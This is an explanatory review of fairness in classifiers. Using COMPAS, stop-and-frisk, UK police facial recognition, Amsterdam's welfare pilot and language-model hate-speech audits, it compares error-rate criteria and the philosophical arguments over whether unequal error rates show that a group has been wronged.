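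The reporters treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, because Northpointe, the developer, told practitioners that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. They counted a person as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, not including traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. The final analysis covered 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

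| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |
| False omission rate | 35% | 29% |
| Overall error rate | 36% | 33% |

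ProPublica based its complaint on the gap in false positive rates. Among people whom police arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. If a low score makes release more likely, both gaps favoured white defendants.

ProPublica's own figures roughly support Northpointe's defence that its scores satisfied predictive parity. Among defendants with a medium or high score, police later rearrested 63% of those who were Black and 59% of those who were white. A judge who saw such a score therefore had slightly more reason to expect a new arrest if the defendant was Black.

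Chouldechova found that both sides had their numbers right. They had divided the same errors by different totals. The 805 Black defendants who had a medium or high score but no new arrest were 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, and 37% of the 2,174 with a medium or high score. The 349 white defendants with the same outcome were 23% of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest, and 41% of the 854 with a medium or high score.

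The size of the gap depends on which scores count as high risk. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating. The records contain too few Asian and Native American defendants for similar comparisons. In a model that adjusted for age, sex and criminal history, the margins of error for these two groups were about seven and eleven times as large as for Black defendants.

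*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had left out people with less than two years of follow-up unless they had been rearrested. This mistake raised the dataset's overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It has little effect on the FPR and FNR, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, but it inflates the share of medium and high scores that were correct. If the FPR and FNR for all defendants stay at 32% and 37%, correcting the rearrest rate lowers that share from 61% to about 52%. The mistake therefore affects Northpointe's defence more than ProPublica's complaint. The rearrest rates for Black and white defendants, 51% and 39%, come from the same dataset and are probably too high as well.

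Arrests are an unreliable record of crime, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai emphasise, and correcting the dataset does not solve that problem. Jail also distorts the labels, because detained defendants have little opportunity to reoffend. One of ProPublica's analyses excluded time spent locked up, but nobody can observe what those defendants would have done if free.

The table also counts scores rather than judges' decisions. A judge could release someone with a high score or detain someone with a low one, so the table does not show how many of the 805 Black defendants went to jail because of the error. It does not show what would have happened without COMPAS, or with a version that had equal error rates, either.

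### Stop-and-frisk and the people nobody stopped

New York's stop-and-frisk records have an even larger gap. Police learned whether pedestrians were armed only by stopping them, so the records have no labels for people who weren't stopped.

Zafar and colleagues use weapon discovery rates as an example of disparate mistreatment, but later in the paper they use a different measure, citing a study by Goel and colleagues as evidence that "false positive rates in stops" were higher for Black people than for white people.

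In the 2012 records, police found weapons on 15% of the white people and 3% of the Black people they stopped, so the false discovery rates were 85% and 97%. The false positive rate (FPR), by contrast, is the share of all unarmed pedestrians whom the police stopped, and calculating it requires the number of unarmed people they did not stop.

A group can have a higher false discovery rate than another but a lower false positive rate. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 500 are armed, and the discovery rates are the same as in New York.

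| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Weapons found | 300 | 30 |
| False discovery rate | 85% | 97% |
| Unarmed people stopped | 1,700 of 9,500 | 970 of 9,500 |
| False positive rate | 18% | 10% |

If the police made only 200 stops in group A and still found weapons in 15% of them, they would stop 170 unarmed people, and the group's FPR would be about 2%. The false discovery rates would not change, but group B would now have the higher FPR.

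New York police stopped Black residents far more often than white residents relative to their shares of the population, so unarmed Black people very probably faced a higher false positive rate (FPR) than unarmed white people. A low discovery rate is not evidence of this difference. It also does not prove that officers required less suspicion before stopping Black people, because it averages over obvious and borderline cases.

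The missing labels also affect any classifier trained on the stop records. Its FPR is measured only on people whom officers had already stopped, and is the share of unarmed people in that group whom the classifier would also stop. A developer could equalise this rate between races and still leave a gap in the FPR among pedestrians in general.

### Facial recognition in the UK

British police try to identify unknown suspects by comparing a picture, such as a CCTV still, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software measures how similar the faces are and lists the photographs that score above a threshold. A trained operator and an investigating officer are supposed to check any match and look for other evidence before acting on it.

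The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives error rates for the software, developed by the company Cognitec. The test used pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and about 180,000 custody photographs divided equally between men and women from three ethnic groups. A search counted as a false negative if the database held another photograph of the volunteer and the software failed to return it, and as a false positive if the database held none and the software returned anyone.

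| Threshold | FPR, white | FPR, Asian | FPR, Black | FNR, white | FNR, Asian | FNR, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 13.1% |

Raising the threshold lowered every group's false positive rate until all of them reached zero. For people at risk of a false match, this achieved equality without levelling down, because no group's rate had to rise. But the false negative rate rose for every group, and unequally: the software missed 13% of Black volunteers and 2% of Asian volunteers. A miss usually helps the person in the picture, whom the police fail to identify, and harms the victim of the crime.

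The averages for each ethnic group hide a large difference between the sexes. At a threshold of 0.80, the FPR was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. The figure for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%.

These rates are classified by the group of the person in the police's picture, but a false match harms the person whose custody photograph comes up. Most people falsely matched are from the same group as the person in the picture. The National Physical Laboratory therefore estimated who would appear as the top false match if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. The table compares its results for a threshold of 0.70 with each group's share of the arrests.

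| | Share of arrests | Share of top false matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |

White men would still be the largest group among the false matches, because police search for them most often. But Asian men's share of the false matches would be nearly four times their share of arrests, and Black women's share would be about nine times theirs. Neither the error rates nor these shares will carry over exactly to the real database, which contains a different mix of people and is about 100 times larger than the test database, creating more chances for a false match.

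### The dispute over the match threshold

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

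The higher threshold protected people in the database who would otherwise have come up as false matches, especially women, Black and Asian people, and people aged 40 or under. The reversal removed that protection. Victims of crime may have lost from the higher threshold and gained from its reversal, but this depends on how many of the matches lost at the higher threshold were correct, and the published figures do not separate correct matches from false ones.

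In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of the correct matches. The number of matches fell much more in actual police use, for which there are two possible explanations. Most of the lost matches may have been false, in which case the police lost few real leads. Or police pictures may be so much worse than the test photographs that many correct matches score below 0.90 and real leads were lost.

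The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office says that, at the police's setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, this corresponds to a threshold of roughly 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false positives are large. Neither the Home Office nor the police had told the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), about the bias, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

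As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match. A year later, police inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), summarising Guardian reporting. Some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on matches. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces new legislation and an independent watchdog.

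The government has also bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which used the same photographs, the new software made no errors for any group across a wide range of thresholds. A more accurate classifier can remove a gap that the police could previously close only by missing more suspects.

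Outside that range, error rates differed between groups again. At a threshold high enough to miss 5% of people overall, the software missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men. The test photographs were also generally good, but the inspectors found that police had uploaded pictures that were blurred or contained several faces. A perfect score on clear photographs of 401 people therefore does not show that the groups will have equal error rates in police work.

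### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tested its welfare classifier, Smart Check, for bias before using it on anyone. The model selected applications for further investigation, so a false positive meant an unnecessary investigation of an honest applicant. When early tests revealed bias, the city revised the model. According to its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age and nationality.

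The city then tried Smart Check on live applications. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective enough and gave journalists several versions of the model and data from the pilot.

Ending the pilot left applicants subject to errors by the city's staff instead of the model's. The city's earlier analysis had found that staff treated groups less equally than the model did on almost every characteristic. If that analysis was right, some applicants may have been better off with the biased model. The pilot gave the city reason to doubt its earlier tests, but comparing the model with staff would require error rates for both on similar applications. Correct labels are also hard to get here, because a city has to investigate an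 application to find out whether anything is wrong with it.

Few authorities have checked their models for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

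### Language models as hate-speech classifiers

Differences between groups can also come from the test itself. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) audited four commercial language models that can label text as hateful or not. They used HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test statements, many about one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful statements, was above 95% for all four models.

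One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly labelled 10.4% of HateCheck's non-hateful statements about Black people as hateful. For every other group, the rate was 3.6% or less. But the statements were not the same for each group. Eight of the model's 13 errors about Black people involved reclaimed slurs (insults that members of a group have adopted for themselves), which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

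For a fairer comparison, Wang and Song used 421 sentence templates that HateCheck fills in with the name of each group in turn. They calculated a group's excess error as

excess = average over templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six groups)

where an error counts as 1 and a correct label as 0. On the 96 non-hateful templates, GLM's excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Most of the apparent gap had come from differences between the test statements.

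The matched figure measures how the model reacts to the name of a group when nothing else changes, so it leaves out errors about language that only some groups use. If a platform deletes a Black user's harmless post because it contains a reclaimed slur, that user is still harmed, even though the model treats matched sentences almost equally. The 10.4% does not estimate this harm either, because researchers chose how many reclaimed slurs to put in the test.

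As with facial recognition, the group for which an error rate is calculated may not be the group harmed by the errors. HateCheck sorts statements by the people they are about. A false positive silences the writer, who may or may not belong to the group discussed, while a false negative leaves that group exposed to abuse.

Gaps in false negatives remained after matching. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. For 22 of the 30 templates in which Hy4 missed hate against women, its explanation described the statement as personal dislike or as not targeting a group. When the same words were about another group, the model classified them as an attack on people with a protected characteristic.

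Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the models' instructions. The excess for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not mention immigration status, so immigrants lost protection under Hy4, whose excess for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

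Confidence intervals matter when an audit has so few errors. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) propose that auditors decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable and declare a violation only if the data give strong evidence of a larger one. With a limit of one percentage point, GLM's excess for Black people would not count as a violation, because its interval starts at 0.2 points, below the limit. Hy4's excess for women would count, because its interval runs from 4.1 to 9.6 points even with the definition added. For auditors who want an early warning instead of a formal finding, Tang and colleagues offer tests that detect more real violations but raise more false alarms.

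## Whether unequal error rates show that a group has been wronged

Zafar and colleagues treat a difference in error rates between groups as unfair in itself. Many statisticians and philosophers disagree, though some of them accept such a gap as a clue that something may be wrong. If they are right, a developer who closes every gap will sometimes impose losses on people when there was no injustice to correct.

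### One standard, different error rates

Suppose every defendant in a court has either a 60% or a 20% risk of reoffending. The judge knows each defendant's true risk and detains everyone whose risk is above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 60%, detained | 500 | 200 |
| Risk of 20%, released | 500 | 800 |
| Detained, but would not have reoffended | 200 | 80 |
| Released and reoffended | 100 | 160 |
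| False positive rate | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 400 (25%) | 160 of 280 (57%) |

The judge applies the same threshold to everyone, and 40% of the people detained in each group would not have reoffended. Yet the false positive rate is three times as high in group A, only because a larger share of its members are above the threshold.

To find out whether a judge is harder on one group, economists would compare people at the margin, meaning the least risky person the judge detains in each group. An error rate also includes everyone far from the margin, so it depends on how risk is distributed within the group as well as on how the judge behaves. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

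The judge could equalise the false positive rates by detaining 200 more people from group B with a 20% risk of reoffending, of whom 160 would not have reoffended. Or the judge could release about 333 people from group A with a 60% risk, of whom 200 would reoffend. Either way, the judge would have to treat people with the same risk differently depending on their group.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel make this argument in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, and they prefer to judge a policy by its costs and benefits. If detaining someone costs *c* and preventing a crime is worth *b*, detention does more good than harm when

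risk > *c*/*b*

If preventing a violent crime does four times as much good as a detention does harm, a court should detain defendants whose risk of committing one is above 25%. Corbett-Davies and Goel apply this threshold to the Broward County data, in which police rearrested 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Equalising the false positive rates with the smallest loss of net benefit would require a threshold of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Their text reverses these two figures, which contradicts their discussion of who loses.) The court would then jail some white defendants whose risk was too low to justify detention and release some Black defendants whose risk was high enough to justify it. The victims of any crimes those released defendants committed would mostly come from their own communities.

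On this accounting, both groups lose. But the result for Black people comes from adding together the effects on defendants and potential victims. A Black defendant with a 28% risk goes free under the higher threshold and is better off. Whether the group as a whole has lost depends on how much that defendant's freedom counts.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also give an example in which a group's FPR improves as its situation gets worse. Suppose prosecutors begin charging people with minor drug offences, and most of those charged are Black. These defendants have a low risk of violence, so judges release them before trial. The FPR for Black defendants then falls, because the number who will not commit a violent crime has grown while the number detained has not.

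A developer can lower a group's FPR by making predictions about it worse. In the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually merged high-risk and low-risk Black defendants, giving them all the same average score. The FPRs became equal only when the score ranked Black defendants barely better than chance, with its AUC down from 0.76 to 0.57. The AUC for white defendants was 0.75, so poorer information about Black defendants did not explain the original gap in FPRs. This weakens Hardt and colleagues' argument that requiring equal error rates encourages decision makers to collect better data, at least for FPRs.

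Applying the same threshold to everyone does not guarantee fairness. A bank that wants to avoid Black customers could score applicants only by neighbourhood and ignore their incomes. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups, but the bank still refuses creditworthy Black applicants in poorer areas. A single threshold can also be unfair when the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. Women who score 7 on COMPAS reoffend about as often as men who score 5, so a judge who detained everyone who scored 7 or higher would detain women at a lower risk of reoffending than men.

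Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different thresholds may be right in some cases, for example if detention does more damage to one group or if easier credit would reduce a long-standing gap in wealth. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects more broadly that most definitions of algorithmic bias treat it as a departure from maximum profit, which builds in the interests of the decision maker. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups. A cost-benefit threshold can take account of this only if whoever sets *c* and *b* includes the welfare of the people affected.

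### Hedden's coins

The groups in the invented court had different base rates, but Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that a fair predictor can have unequal error rates even when base rates are the same.

In Hedden's example, each person is randomly given a coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The best possible method is to predict heads if the labelled chance is above 0.5. This method ignores the rooms, so it can hardly be unfair to anyone because of their room.

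| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 40% |
| False omission rate | 12.5% | 40% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |

The predictor shows disparate mistreatment in all five versions and also fails demographic parity. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration within groups. Errors are more common in room B because its coins are closer to fair, which makes their flips harder to predict.

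Hedden concludes that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness, since a single fair predictor that violates a criterion shows that fairness doesn't require it. But a violated criterion may still be evidence of unfairness in a real system. Hedden accepts that races, unlike rooms, have a history of oppression and influence both how people behave and what their records contain.

*People Are Not Coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022; summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute) replies that the label in Hedden's example describes a person's own coin, whereas a recidivism tool estimates a person's risk from the records of other people who resemble them. The two kinds of prediction may therefore have to meet different standards of fairness. But Hedden also describes a version with real predictions, in which defendants assessed by any calibrated recidivism tool are divided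 between two rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but the tool has not been unfair to anyone because of their room. The difference in how the predictions are made therefore cannot fully answer Hedden's argument. The stronger reply is that race, unlike a room, may affect what the records show about a person.

*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that algorithms should not have to meet fairness requirements that do not apply elsewhere, and so rejects calibration, the one surviving criterion, as a necessary condition of fairness. It does not rule out, in principle, adjusting an algorithm's results to counteract unequal false positive rates.

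### Long's grading example

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, asks whether a group's higher false positive rate gives its members any reason to complain. In Long's example, a teacher grades two sections of 30 students, and every paper deserves either an A or a B. In each section, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
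| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate (wrongly given a B) | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A but got a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to be misgraded in his section as in Section 1. According to Long, Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his section. The teacher would have graded the same paper the same way in Section 1, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been there. Long argues that a group's higher false positive rate does not show that the procedure is unfair to its members if none of them has a reason to prefer being in the other group.

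The example's numbers need correcting because only the Bs are equally reliable in both sections. In Section 1, 18 of 20 As are correct, compared with only 6 of 10 in Section 2. To match the reliability of both grades in Section 1, the teacher would have to give about 24 Bs in Section 2, of which about five would be wrong. The FPR in Section 2 would then be nearly 50%, so the correction widens the gap between the sections' FPRs and Long's point still holds.

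The argument depends on the claim that Filbert's paper would get the same grade in either section. The corresponding claim about race is often doubtful. A Black defendant may have a longer arrest record than a white defendant who behaved identically, and would then have good reason to prefer the other group's treatment. However, the complaint would be valid because of the arrests and the score based on them, not because of the FPR.

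Long also points out that equalising FPRs can hurt a disadvantaged group. Suppose a programme gives money to people at high risk of rearrest. A single threshold would again produce a higher FPR for Black defendants, but the false positives would now receive money. To equalise the rates, the programme would have to raise the threshold for Black defendants and refuse some of them money that it gave to white defendants with the same risk.

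Long suggests that equal false positive rates seem fair because they resemble a fair lottery. If 150 people are eligible for a trip with 120 places, everyone should have the same 20% chance of missing out, whether they are men or women. But the lottery's organiser knows who is eligible, whereas a judge does not know which defendants are harmless and must weigh the risk of a false positive against that of a false negative for each of them.

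Long nevertheless thinks that a high FPR can do harm. If a large share of a community's harmless members are in jail, each further detention may do more damage to the community, and outsiders may draw hostile conclusions about the people who live there. These harms could justify a higher threshold for that group. A court could raise the threshold because of the harm each error does, even if FPRs were already equal.

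### A reason for suspicion

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, takes a position between these critics and Zafar and colleagues. Equal predictive accuracy concerns what a judge should believe about someone with a given score, but fairness usually concerns how people are treated. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. An unequal ratio is an important reason to suspect unfairness, though it is not itself unfair. Someone who accepts many false positives to avoid a few false negatives in one group, and does the reverse in another, may care less about the first group's interests.

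The COMPAS scores look suspicious when judged by the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's data, this ratio was about 1.5 for Black defendants and about 0.8 for white defendants.

In the invented court, the ratio is 2 to 1 in group A and 1 to 2 in group B, although the judge applies the same threshold to everyone. A difference in this ratio is therefore only grounds for suspicion. Similarly, a higher false positive rate could mean that a group faces a lower threshold, which is discrimination, or that it has a higher base rate.

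An investigator can try to tell these explanations apart by checking whether a given score corresponds to the same chance of the outcome in each group and whether decision makers apply the same threshold to both. COMPAS scores correspond to roughly the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants, so different rearrest rates probably explain much of the gap in error rates. This leaves open whether rearrest is the right outcome to measure.

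Hellman's view also supports making algorithms more accurate, because this reduces the unfairness without adding errors for anyone. Hellman argues that the law restricts the use of race for this purpose less than many developers assume.

### When the true labels are wrong

The discussion so far assumes that the recorded labels are correct. If arrests are a biased record of crime, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue, groups can have equal error rates measured against arrests but unequal error rates measured against actual crimes.

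Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, work out which assumptions about the data justify which criterion. They distinguish the outcome that matters, *y′*, such as whether someone commits another crime, from the recorded outcome, *y*, such as whether police arrest them. A classifier amplifies disparity if the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions is larger than the gap in *y′*:

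|P(*ŷ* = 1 | *z* = 0) − P(*ŷ* = 1 | *z* = 1)| > |P(*y′* = 1 | *z* = 0) − P(*y′* = 1 | *z* = 1)|

A criterion is justified, in their account, if it rules out amplification but still permits a classifier that predicts *y′* perfectly. They consider two opposite assumptions, which they call worldviews:

- "What you see is what you get" means that the records are accurate, so *y* = *y′*. Equalised odds is then justified.
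- "We're all equal" means that *y′* is equally common in both groups, so any difference in the records comes from bias. Demographic parity is then justified.

In an earlier example, a classifier with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups labelled 45% of one group and 35% of the other positive, because their recorded base rates were 50% and 30%. If those records are accurate, the true gap is 20 percentage points and the classifier's gap is only 10, so it does not amplify the difference. If the groups actually behave alike, the true gap is zero and all 10 points are amplification. The classifier satisfies equalised odds in both cases.

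Demographic parity never amplifies a disparity, but it limits accuracy when the groups' true rates differ. If they differ by 20 points, a classifier that satisfies demographic parity can average at most 90% accuracy across the two groups.

Yeom and Tschantz think neither extreme is likely to be true, so they add a number *α* for the share of the recorded gap that is real. A classifier passes their test if its gap in positive predictions is no more than *α* times the recorded gap. The classifier above passes if at least half of the 20-point difference is real and fails otherwise. But nobody can work out *α* from the records, since *y′* is usually unobservable. People who agree about what counts as discrimination can therefore disagree about COMPAS if they have different beliefs about policing.

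Yeom and Tschantz also find that disparity amplification and disparate mistreatment do not imply each other. Suppose half of each group is truly positive. A classifier that is always right about one group and always wrong about the other labels half of each group positive, so it does not amplify disparity, even though its error rates are 0% and 100%. A classifier that labels everyone in one group positive and everyone in the other negative has an overall error rate of 50% in both groups, but it amplifies disparity as much as possible. Yeom and Tschantz leave open what kind of real difference between groups, if any, could justify a gap in error rates.

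They treat all such tests as a starting point for investigation and do not offer a method for passing them. Long similarly recommends directly correcting the difference between rearrest and reoffending. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that practitioners often predict arrests for violent crime instead of all arrests, because researchers believe those records are less biased. This reduces the problem but does not solve it, and it changes what the court is predicting.

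### Equality when nobody gains

Even if the labels are accurate and the gap is unfair, a developer might be able to close it only by making one group worse off. Philosophers have long used such cases to attack the idea that equality is valuable in itself. They call this the levelling-down objection.

Mittelstadt and colleagues apply the levelling-down objection to classifiers. If equality is all that matters, abolishing public housing is an improvement because nobody has it afterwards, and a lifeboat that will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard should sink with all three. The objection relies on the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone.

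Few egalitarians accept these conclusions. Most are pluralists, who value equality along with other things such as welfare. They can say that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect, because it is more equal, but worse overall. The levelling-down objection therefore defeats only strict egalitarians, who value only equality, unless its supporters can also show that an outcome that is better for nobody cannot be better in any respect.

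A pluralist would still have to explain why error rates in particular should be equal. Egalitarians usually care about how well people's lives go or whether they can live together as equal citizens. Jailing more harmless white defendants would bring the false positive rates closer together without helping the Black defendants already in jail.

Equality can also matter for its effects. Large inequalities may make the worst-off servile and the better-off arrogant, and they can divide a community. By this reasoning, levelling down might eventually help people it does not help at first. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Benton County in Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Nobody gained a licence, but the county meant the measure to be temporary and to speed up equal treatment, and gay and lesbian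 residents understood it that way.

The same act can have the opposite meaning. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). Neither Black nor white residents could then use the pools, but the city had shown that it would rather have none than let Black residents share them.

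Whether a loss is necessary also depends on what is being distributed. A college with a fixed sports budget may have to cut men's teams to fund women's teams properly, but a hospital testing for cancer does not have to miss more tumours in men to find more in women. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down will rarely be justified in machine learning, and that developers seldom collect the evidence they would need to justify it. Their argument is strongest for medical predictions, where an accurate prediction for one patient does not harm another. It is weaker for loans and jobs, where accepting one person may mean refusing another.

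### What lay people judge fair

Surveys can show whether the people subject to these systems share the experts' views, though they cannot establish whether a gap is wrong. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) presented participants with pairs of hypothetical algorithms and asked which was more discriminatory. Each answer determined the next pair, so a few questions could identify the criterion that best matched a person's choices. Demographic parity was the best match for most people in both scenarios tested, predicting criminal risk and skin cancer. This remained true when the researchers explained the alternatives.

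Demographic parity ignores the true labels, so these participants did not seem to share the concern with misclassification behind Zafar and colleagues' definition. Demographic parity is also the easiest criterion to see in a small set of examples, which may partly explain its popularity, even though the researchers tried to make the others easier to evaluate.

*An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) found more support for equal error rates. The study asked 502 online workers to compare two models for granting bail, each of which equalised one property between racial groups and left another unequal. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. If accuracy stands for how reliable a prediction is, this is the opposite of the preference that the philosophical case against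 equalising false positive rates would support. The preference was not overwhelming, and in every comparison a sizeable share of participants strongly favoured each side.
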